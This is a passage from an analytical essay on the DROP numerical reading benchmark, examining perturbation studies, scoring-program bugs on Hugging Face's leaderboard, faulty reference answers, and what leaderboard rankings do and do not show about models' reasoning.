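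Editing the passage is more informative. If the painting's price becomes $17.3 million, a model that uses the passage will answer 5.3 million, while a model that relies on memory will still answer 4.3 million. The unchanged answer shows that the model didn't use the edited price, but not whether its memory came from coverage of the auction or from the DROP file.

### Passages from later versions of Wikipedia

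Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, changed test passages using real edits by Wikipedia editors. They searched the history of each passage's source article for an edit to the passage, then replaced the old text with the next version. They kept the questions and reference answers the same. They argued that these edits are a more realistic test than artificial ones because real text undergoes such changes.

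They applied this to nine reading tests, including both versions of SQuAD and DROP's development questions. DROP doesn't record which article each passage came from, so they had GPT-4o mini guess the title. They kept a pair of passages only if both versions had more than 500 characters, and checked that the reference answers still appeared in the edited text.

The DROP evaluation covered 13 open models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. The prompt told the models to give only the answer, with no explanation. An answer counted as correct if it contained any of the reference answers, a looser rule than EM or F1.

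Every model did worse with the edited passages. Scores fell by an average of 22.24% relative to each model's original score, so a model that had answered 50% of the questions correctly would typically fall to about 39%. The results for some of the models are below, with their losses on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) and HotpotQA (questions that combine facts from several paragraphs) for comparison.

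| Model | Loss on DROP | Loss on BoolQ | Loss on HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 43.23% | 1.24% gain | 2.64% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 7.83% | 3.88% | 4.92% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 21.55% | 2.93% | 4.85% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 21.61% | 3.60% | 4.68% |
| Falcon3, 10 billion | 12.86% | 4.42% | 5.86% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 14.70% | 4.64% | 5.51% |
| Average of all 13 | 22.24% | 3.89% | 4.71% |

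DROP had the largest average loss of the seven tests in this comparison. Wu and colleagues concluded that natural edits significantly impair the models' discrete reasoning.

The result doesn't support that conclusion well. Checking that the reference answer still appears in the passage makes sense for SQuAD, where every answer is a span of the passage. But most DROP answers are numbers, and many of them don't appear in the original passage either. The painting question would fail the check in both versions of its passage, because neither contains 4300000. The questions that pass are therefore less likely to need arithmetic and more likely to be answerable by copying from the passage.

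The check can also miss wrong reference answers. Suppose a football summary mentions only two of a kicker's three field goals, and a question about how many he made has the answer 2. An editor adds the third, so the right answer becomes 3. If a 2 still appears in the passage, perhaps in a score, the question stays in the test with its old answer, and a model that counts correctly is marked wrong.

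Wu and colleagues had people check some of the edited passages, but only for SQuAD. In 86% of 210 cases where an edit had made at least one older model fail, people could still find the right answer. The share for DROP may well be lower, because its answers often depend on several sentences and an edit to any of them can change the result.

The DROP test was probably small as well. The paper doesn't give its size, but four models lost 20.0%, 22.22%, 18.18% and 33.32%, which are almost exactly 1/5, 2/9, 2/11 and 1/3. Such simple fractions are common when a model has answered only a few dozen questions correctly, but would be unlikely with thousands. A small test would also help explain why two Llama 3.2 models lost such different amounts, 43.23% and 7.83%.

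Some of the loss may still reflect a real weakness. In SQuAD, the sentence with the answer was unchanged in 71.5% of the cases that the older models answered correctly before and after the edit, but in only 34.5% of those where the edit made a model fail. Edits evidently do harm when they change the relevant sentence. A DROP question often depends on two or three sentences, so an edit is more likely to change one of them.

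Wu and colleagues acknowledge that memorization could also have affected the results. A model that remembered an original passage would tend to repeat the original answer, which would count as correct. Such contamination would make the models look more robust than they were.

None of the 13 models was near the frontier even in 2025, and the instruction to give only an answer kept them from writing out their reasoning. The study tested GPT-4o only on edited SQuAD passages. Its score fell from 93.16% to 85.90% on one set and from 80.09% to 75.11% on another, but the researchers had built both sets from questions on which edits made older models fail. On the unselected SQuAD passages, most open models lost less than 1.5%.

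### The older tests on newer models

Of the four earlier kinds of test, only the contrast sets have been directly repeated on DROP with large language models. Gill and colleagues found that o3-mini was more consistent on them than MTMSN had been.

The rise is real progress, but MTMSN was trained on DROP and o3-mini is a general model, so the two may have failed for different reasons. Nobody seems to have broken down o3-mini's errors by whether the edit reversed a comparison or moved an event, so it is unclear whether the model still answers as if passages present events in chronological order.

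No one appears to have published results for models from 2024 to 2026 on Al-Negheimish and colleagues' DROP tests, which shuffled or shortened the questions or supplied the wrong passage, or on Kim and colleagues' test, which multiplied the numbers. Studies of scrambled text have used material other than DROP. It is therefore unknown how many DROP questions a current model could answer without the passage.

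The changed-number test would be the most useful one to repeat, because a model can't pass it by remembering answers. It would also take the most work, because someone would have to record which numbers each answer depends on, which DROP doesn't do, and recalculate every reference answer.

### Word problems with new numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues did this for GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems without long passages. They turned 100 of the problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. A program calculated the new answers, so the faulty reference answers that spoiled Kim and colleagues' addition sets couldn't arise in the same way.

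Many smaller models lost several points on the new versions of the problems. GPT-4o scored 95.0% on the 100 original problems and 94.9% on the new versions, so memorised answers can't account for much of its original score.

Accuracy fell much further when problems included a remark that sounded relevant but had no bearing on the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, since small kiwis still count, but some models subtracted the five and answered 185. With such remarks, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 63.1%, and that of o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before answering, fell to 77.4%.

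*Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) tested a similar change a year later on GSM8K and on problems from AIME 2025, the mathematics competition. It added irrelevant sentences, some with numbers and some without. Sentences with numbers lowered accuracy by close to 10% or more for most of the open models, and by 16.07% in the worst case. Four commercial models lost only a little accuracy. All the models lost more accuracy when the added sentences contained numbers.

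T5 and BART had similar trouble with such sentences on DROP. Choosing the relevant numbers seems to have remained harder for language models than calculating with them, although the stronger models have become much better at choosing them. Nearly every DROP question requires this choice, so the stronger models' high scores probably reflect real skill at finding the right numbers.

Changes that keep the meaning the same can also affect scores. *Brittlebench* (2026) altered six multiple-choice tests, including one of mathematical word problems, with typing errors, odd spacing and rewording. Letting Claude Opus 4.5 write out its reasoning made it more robust to these changes on most of the six tests.

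### Right once and right every time

In November 2026, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test of this kind for the newest models. It tests 18 models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading providers on 544 questions that people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them.

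The questions come in 136 families of four. Each family has one original question and three variations with different wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). This let Kelly and colleagues measure whether a model was right on a single try and whether it stayed right over repeated tries at every question in a family.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time across a whole family, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. All five could solve every family when they had several tries and needed only one success, so they had the necessary abilities but didn't use them reliably.

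The fall from about 97% to 86% looks large, but as with DROP's contrast sets, some fall is to be expected. If a family requires four correct tries at each of its four questions, a model needs 16 right answers in a row. With a 97% chance each time and independent errors, it would manage this in

0.97^16 ≈ 0.61, or 61% of families.

The models did far better than that. Their errors were concentrated in certain families, and they were reliable on most of the others. This is better for users than the same number of errors scattered at random, provided they can tell which tasks the model is unreliable on.

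The choice of questions also made the exam harder than everyday use. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got it wrong in four tries. The results therefore cover only easy questions that models are known to get wrong.

The exam is only loosely comparable to DROP. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and DROP has no pictures. Extra reasoning also helped much more with text and symbols than with images. Only 12 of the 544 questions are in the category for basic arithmetic and calculation, so the exam provides little evidence of how reliably the newest models add and subtract. It also doesn't test whether they pick the right two numbers from a passage that contains twenty. A similar exam for DROP would ask each question several times and in several versions, with different numbers in the passage, and give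 credit only if the model answered every version correctly every time.

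## What a place on the leaderboard shows

Al-Negheimish and colleagues concluded from their experiments that standard metrics such as F1 and exact match (EM) are "incapable of measuring progress" in numerical reasoning. They added that leaderboard rankings can lead people to believe falsely that models have reached human parity. In a 2023 doctoral thesis, *Towards numerical reasoning in machine reading comprehension*, Al-Negheimish wrote that relying only on such metrics leads to "a false illusion of progress".

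These statements combine three claims that need different evidence:

- Scores overstate ability, so a model with a score of 80 can do less of the intended reasoning than the number suggests.
- Rankings are wrong, so a model near the top may be no better at the task than one further down.
- There was no progress, so the models of 2021 reasoned no better than those of 2019.

Some of these can be true without the others. For example, bathroom scales that add five kilos to everyone's weight still show who is heavier and who has gained weight.

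### Inflated scores and real progress

The contrast sets support the claim that scores overstate ability. MTMSN scored 79.9 F1 on DROP's own test and 54.2 on the questions that Gardner and colleagues edited. On the four other datasets where people answered both original and edited questions, people scored at most 6.8 points lower on the edited ones. If people lost 6.8 points on DROP's edited questions, they would score about 90, and their lead over MTMSN would grow from about 16 points to about 35. Al-Negheimish and colleagues were therefore right to warn against claims of human parity.

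Gains on the leaderboard seem to reflect some real progress, not just better use of shortcuts. TASE, a later model than MTMSN, leads it by 83.62 to 79.99 on the leaderboard and by 60.4 to 54.2 on the hand-written edits. A lead that came only from shortcuts should have shrunk on the edits, but this one grew. The two scores on the edits come from separate studies, though, which may have run the models a little differently. When Kim and colleagues multiplied the numbers in DROP's passages by 100, NumNet+, GenBERT, NumNet and NAQANet also finished in the same order as on the original passages.

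The 2021 study's figures also give a rough measure of how much of a model's score on numset, the study's 6,848 questions, depends on the passage. The measure is the model's F1 with the right passage minus its F1 with a random one.

| Model | Leaderboard F1 | Numset F1 | Numset F1 minus F1 with a random passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| NumNet+ | 84.84 | 79.80 | 70.36 |
| TASE | 83.62 | 79.22 | 62.86 |
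| NeRd | 81.71 | 79.02 | 64.63 |
| MTMSN | 79.99 | 78.01 | 67.06 |
| GenBERT | 72.35 | 73.25 | 61.61 |
| NAQANet | 47.24 | 45.65 | 28.73 |

NumNet+ leads NAQANet by 34 points on the ordinary numset scores and by 42 points when the points that need no passage are subtracted, which makes the progress look larger. The measure is crude, because a model may guess only when the passage is useless. It also misses shortcuts that use the passage.

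The results on shuffled questions don't suggest that the ranking should be reversed either. TASE and NumNet+, the two highest-ranked of the six models, depended more on word order than NAQANet or NeRd did, though some of their loss may have come from the unfamiliar input.

### Large and small differences in rank

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) write in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a significantly higher ranking score should be strong evidence that one system is better at the task than another. DROP's leaderboard meets this standard for NAQANet and NumNet+, which are almost 38 points apart, but it is much less reliable for systems ranked next to each other.

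NumNet+ is 1.2 points ahead of TASE on the leaderboard. But TASE is ahead by 77.96 to 77.70 on the development questions, where Al-Negheimish and colleagues accepted only the main annotator's answers. They had to train their own copy of NumNet+, which may explain part of the difference. In the table above, TASE drops from second place to fourth after the subtraction, and MTMSN rises from fourth to second. Anyone choosing between these models would need to know which kinds of question each one gets wrong.

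A model's rank can also be a poor guide to a particular skill. In Schlegel and colleagues' football reports, some models with higher DROP scores were worse at distinguishing real goals from those a player had only "almost" scored. Those models could answer only with text, so the result doesn't apply directly to the leaderboard's specialised models.

Singh and colleagues studied a different leaderboard, Chatbot Arena, where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. They found that a few companies could test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Publishing only the best score inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good, because some will score higher by chance.

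On DROP, luck of this kind could not account for much. A model with an EM of 81.5 on 9,622 questions has a standard error of

√(0.815 × 0.185 / 9,622) ≈ 0.004, or 0.4 points.

If 27 versions of a model were equally good, the highest score among them would on average be about two standard errors, or 0.8 points, too high. The real effect would be smaller because versions of the same model tend to get the same questions wrong. Picking the highest-scoring version could therefore reverse the order of models with similar scores, but it could not produce the increase in score from NAQANet to NumNet+.

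### Correct answers that scored zero

A score can also be far too low. In 2023 Hugging Face added DROP to its Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked openly available language models by their average score on several tests. Nearly all the models scored below 10 F1 on DROP. Hugging Face had expected models with high averages on four other tests to do well on DROP too, but only a few did.

One fault was in the way the scoring program handled numbers. In Hugging Face's example, the reference answer is 10. The model wrote 10, left a blank line and started a new passage with the words "Passage: The 2011 census recorded a population of 1,001,360". The prompt had shown it several solved examples in a row, so it answered the question and then began another example. The program scored this output as follows:

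1. It split the text into pieces at spaces, hyphens and vertical bars. It did not split at line breaks, so the 10 and the word "Passage:" stayed together as one piece.
2. It removed punctuation, including the colon after "Passage".
3. It converted every piece that was a number to a standard form. The reference answer became "10.0", but the piece containing 10 and "Passage" was not a number, so the program left it alone.
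4. It separated the remaining words and compared them with the reference answer. The output contained "10", the reference answer was "10.0", and the two did not match.

The correct answer therefore scored 0. Fixing the number format alone would not have helped much. Hugging Face lists seven different words and numbers in the processed output, of which one is the answer. Precision would be 1/7 and recall 1, so F1 would be

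2 × (1/7) × 1 / (1/7 + 1) = 0.25.

The extra words came from a second fault. The program let a model keep writing until it produced a full stop, so a model that followed the format of the examples would give its answer, begin a new passage and stop only at the end of that passage's first sentence. Good models that wrote long outputs therefore scored lower than weaker ones.

The same rule cut off decimals. If the answer was 12.25, the program stopped the model after "12". Hugging Face and the team behind Zeno, a tool for analysing model outputs, examined five models more closely and found that none had got any decimal answers right.

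Hugging Face then cut each stored output at the first line break and recalculated the scores. The new DROP scores correlated with the models' results on other tests, as expected. The original ranking had therefore depended heavily on how a model ended its answer. But the new scores were only approximate, because cutting an output can't restore the digits missing from a decimal. Hugging Face estimated that it would have to rerun more than half of the examples to get correct results. The full update of the leaderboard, which added DROP and two other tests, had already taken eight years of GPU time, much of it for DROP.

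The scoring program closely followed DROP's official code, so Hugging Face could not simply switch to the original. Hugging Face removed DROP from the leaderboard until someone wrote a better version. DROP was not among the six tests when the leaderboard relaunched, according to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*.

A model's score could even depend on how many questions it processed at a time. In the Hugging Face forum thread *drop score unreproducable in local server*, a user reported an F1 of 20.6 when a model processed two questions at a time and 14.6 when it processed eight. The maintainers replied that they always used one at a time, and that this setting was known to affect tests in which models write their answers.

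These faults have little bearing on the 2021 ranking, because the DROP-specific models gave short answers and did not go on to write new passages. For large language models, though, the scoring program can cause a low DROP score, whereas Al-Negheimish and colleagues were worried about scores that were too high.

A similar fault affected the mathematics questions on the same leaderboard. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* reports that a better answer checker moved many models up by 200 places or more, while the top four kept their places. A faulty scoring program can therefore misplace many models without changing which ones lead.

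### Wrong and ambiguous reference answers

Even a perfect scoring program would mark correct answers wrong if the reference answers were wrong. Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2021), in *Discrete Reasoning Templates for Natural Language Understanding*, checked 52 subtraction questions from DROP's development set by hand. Five had wrong reference answers, and one of those five couldn't be answered from the passage.

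MTMSN gave the same wrong answer as the reference on three of the five questions, and NeRd did so on two. A careful reader would match a wrong reference answer only by making the same mistake as the annotator. Both models had trained on tens of thousands of answers from the same pool of crowd workers. They may have learned some of the workers' habits, but five questions are too few to tell.

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) carried out a larger audit. They took random questions from older tests that many researchers considered solved, including 250 from DROP, and gave them to several leading language models. Whenever at least one model disagreed with the reference answer, a researcher read the question. The team removed ambiguous or badly written questions and corrected wrong reference answers. They called the cleaned tests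 "platinum" benchmarks, meaning that a perfect score is possible.

Researchers removed 41 of the 250 DROP questions and found wrong reference answers for another 6, so 47 questions (19%) had a fault. The project's data page on Hugging Face shows that the models all agreed with the reference answer on only 30 questions, and no researcher read those. The page also lists 177 questions as revised, but most revisions just added another way of writing the same answer, such as "one" for "1".

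One of the wrong answers is to a question about how many days a trade fair in Kathmandu was held. The reference answer was 5, but the fair ran from 17 to 22 November and was open on six dates, so Vendrow and colleagues changed it to 6. Under the original answer, a model would have earned full marks by subtracting 17 from 22, and a reader who counted the days would have scored 0.

In another case, a battle ended on 29 September and three executions followed on 10 October. The reference answer is 12 days later, but the correct answer is 11. A careful reader who answers 11 is marked wrong, and so is a model that simply subtracts, since neither 29 − 10 nor any other simple difference between the dates gives 12.

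### Scores near the ceiling

Vendrow and colleagues tested 24 language models available by January 2025. They attribute 77% of the models' errors on the original DROP questions to faults in the test. They had GPT-4o accept any answer equivalent to the reference answer, so differences in wording alone don't explain this figure. On the 209 cleaned questions, the models averaged fewer than seven errors, and OpenAI's o1 made none at its highest reasoning setting.

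Differences between models can also disappear on the cleaned questions. DeepSeek-R1's published F1 on DROP is 92.2, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's is 87.1. On the cleaned questions, DeepSeek-R1 made six errors and the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet made three. That difference is too small to show that Claude was better, but it gives no sign of DeepSeek-R1's published five-point lead. Answer format, prompts and faulty questions may explain much of that lead.

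When a large language model scores 90 on DROP, much of the shortfall from 100 comes from disagreement with the reference answers, so the score probably doesn't mean that the model reasons wrongly on one question in ten. A developer who tries to raise the score from 92 to 94 may be teaching the model to guess what the annotators meant.

Dua and colleagues, who created DROP, scored 96.42 F1 on its test even though some questions are faulty. Each test question has at least two extra reference answers, so an ambiguous question may have several acceptable answers. The creators' knowledge of the test would also have helped them choose the expected reading of such a question.

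The audit does not account for the weaknesses of the DROP-specific models. MTMSN's score fell far too much on the contrast sets for faulty answers to explain. Correcting a reference answer also does not remove a shortcut. A model can answer whether a town has more people or households without the passage, even when the reference answer is correct.

Even a model with a perfect score on 209 questions may still get similar questions wrong. A model that fails 1.4% of the time would have about a 5% chance of answering all 209 correctly, since 0.986^209 ≈ 0.05.

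A model with a high average score can also get one type of question wrong nearly every time. One DROP question asks which happened second, the Russian blockade of Azov or the Treaty of Constantinople. Nine models worked out that the blockade came first and then gave the blockade as their answer. Vendrow and colleagues wrote 50 similar questions and asked each with the events in both orders. Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Small were wrong more than 85% of the time, although guessing would be wrong only half the time. The median error rate on the cleaned DROP questions was under 3%.

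These three models are now old, and their successors may not make this mistake. But the example supports the 2021 study's criticism of relying on overall scores. A model could be useless at answering questions about which event came second and lose almost no points on DROP, because few of its questions take that form.

### Changing what a leaderboard measures

Linzen (2020), in *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?*, traced much of the problem to how researchers divide their data. They usually collect one set of questions and split it at random into training and test parts. Any regularity in the training part will then also appear in the test part, so a model that learns it will score well even if that regularity doesn't hold elsewhere. In DROP, football reports and census descriptions appear in every part.

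Singh and colleagues later measured how much training on test-like data can help. When they raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from similar data, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model may have become better at the kinds of questions people ask on Chatbot Arena rather than better in general.

Linzen proposed a separate leaderboard for generalization, meaning the ability to handle cases unlike those in training. Experts would write test questions that represent how a competent reader should behave and that are hard to answer with shortcuts. Models would not train on the benchmark's questions. The leaderboard would also report results for each kind of question and limit how much text models learn from before the test.

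Developers have adopted part of Linzen's proposal without setting up the leaderboard. Large language models usually answer DROP questions without first training on DROP. But their training sets have grown, whereas Linzen wanted smaller ones. Linzen objected that T5, a 2019 model, had trained on about 130 billion words, while a person hears fewer than 100 million before adulthood. DeepSeek-V4's training set has more than 32 trillion tokens.

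Linzen's proposed limit on training text matters less for DROP than the other proposals, because someone who wants a computer to read financial reports may not care how much text it was trained on. But when models differ in training text, it is harder to tell from a leaderboard how much a model's design contributed to its score. NumNet+ has both a graph for comparing numbers and a much stronger text encoder than NAQANet, so its higher score doesn't show how much the graph helped.

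Gardner and colleagues made the more modest proposal that people who create a test should also release contrast sets for it. Researchers were still using the group's edited DROP questions in 2025, but these did not become part of the usual DROP score. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek have published single F1 figures for their models, without consistency scores.

Al-Negheimish and colleagues also recommended ExplainaBoard, a 2021 project by Pengfei Liu and colleagues meant to add interpretability, interactivity and reliability to ordinary leaderboards. In 2022, DROP's own leaderboard still returned only overall results for the hidden test. Linzen had already noticed that publishing more detailed results doesn't guarantee they will get more attention. GLUE, the collection of short language tests, published separate results for each task, but these never attracted as much interest as the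 average score.

Adjusting for chance is a simpler improvement, and Hugging Face adopted it when it relaunched its leaderboard. The adjusted score is

100 × (score − chance) / (100 − chance),

with negative results set to 0. Suppose model A scores 0 on a test where models write their answers and 52 on a test with two options per question, while model B scores 10 and 40. Model A has the higher ordinary average, 26 against 25. But 52 and 40 are both about what guessing would give. After the adjustment, A's average is 2 and B's is 5.

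The same adjustment would have helped with DROP's comparison questions. NAQANet got 64% of them right and TASE got 83%. If each question offers two candidates, so that guessing gets 50%, the adjusted scores are 27 and 66. This makes NAQANet's weakness much easier to see and the progress from NAQANet to TASE look larger. The adjustment does not correct for guesses that are better than chance.

### Systems that show their steps

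Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo also tried to build systems whose reasoning a person could check. Their *Discrete Reasoning Templates* handles subtraction questions by splitting each into two questions. A question about how many more households a town has than married couples living together becomes one about the number of households and one about the number of couples. A BERT model trained on SQuAD finds each number in the passage, and ordinary code calculates the difference.

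On the 52 subtraction questions that the researchers checked, this system got 74.4% right, compared with 73% for NeRd and 86.5% for MTMSN. On a larger set of 892 questions, it got 64% right and MTMSN got 81.3%. It needed only 200 labeled examples to learn how to split questions, although the BERT model was trained separately on SQuAD. The system was less accurate than MTMSN, but a person could see which question led to each number.

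*Augmenting Large Language Models with Symbolic Rule Learning for Robust Numerical Reasoning* (Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo, 2023) replaced the handmade subtraction template. A large language model splits the question, and a program called ILASP learns from three worked examples how to combine the answers. For a town with 15,137 households and 10,898 families, it learns to subtract and returns 4,239.

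The system got 80.8% of the 52 subtraction questions right when it used a language model from Cohere. The same language model got 46.2% when it wrote out its own reasoning. On questions that require subtracting a percentage from 100, the system got 90.8%, close to MTMSN's 94.2%. But on a broader sample of addition and subtraction questions, it got only 29.4%, compared with 72.6% for MTMSN. The system supported only three operations and could not handle questions with several layers of reasoning.

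These systems show their steps, which makes some shortcuts easier to detect. A model that always subtracts the second census figure from the first can do so without identifying which figure counts households. These systems must answer a question about the number of households, and a person can check whether they found the right figure. The BERT model may still have used a shortcut to answer that smaller, easier question.

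Current language models also write out their reasoning, but it may not determine the answer. For example, some models put the blockade of Azov first and then named it as the second event. Vendrow and colleagues could still see from the written steps that the models had got the dates right and failed afterwards. In the 2023 system, code calculates the answer from the steps, so this mismatch can't happen.

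The other remedy Al-Negheimish and colleagues tried was to train models to label scrambled text as invalid. They found a sign, on a different task, that this taught models more than how to detect scrambling. They tested BERT on sentence pairs in which the second sentence copies a run of words from the first but doesn't follow from it. For instance, "The players smiled" doesn't follow from "The coach of the players smiled". Ordinary BERT got 0.58% of these pairs right, and BERT with the extra training got 38.14%. The researchers have not reported a comparable test on DROP.

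### The case for a simple leaderboard

Linzen criticised existing leaderboards but defended comparing models by one or a few numbers. Some research groups are good at writing tests, others at designing models, and others have the engineers and computers to train them. A shared score lets each group do its own part and build on the others' work.

DROP's leaderboard also made results comparable by giving every group the same secret questions and the same scoring program. The DROP scores that developers publish for large language models have no such common standard. Hugging Face started its own leaderboard after its researchers found it nearly impossible to reproduce developers' published scores, often because the developers had chosen prompts and settings that suited their own models.

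Public scores also help people find faults. Al-Negheimish and colleagues chose their six models from DROP's leaderboard because the models' creators had released them. Hugging Face found its scoring errors because some of the thousands of people who could see the results asked why good models were doing so badly. A company that tested its models privately might have blamed the models instead of the scoring.

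The more detailed tests can't replace a large one. DROP's contrast sets contain 947 edited questions, so a model's score on them has a margin of error of about three points. The margin is less than one point on the hidden test, which has 9,622 questions. The edited questions are enough to show that MTMSN's leaderboard score overstated its ability, but not to rank two models with scores as close as those of TASE and NumNet+.
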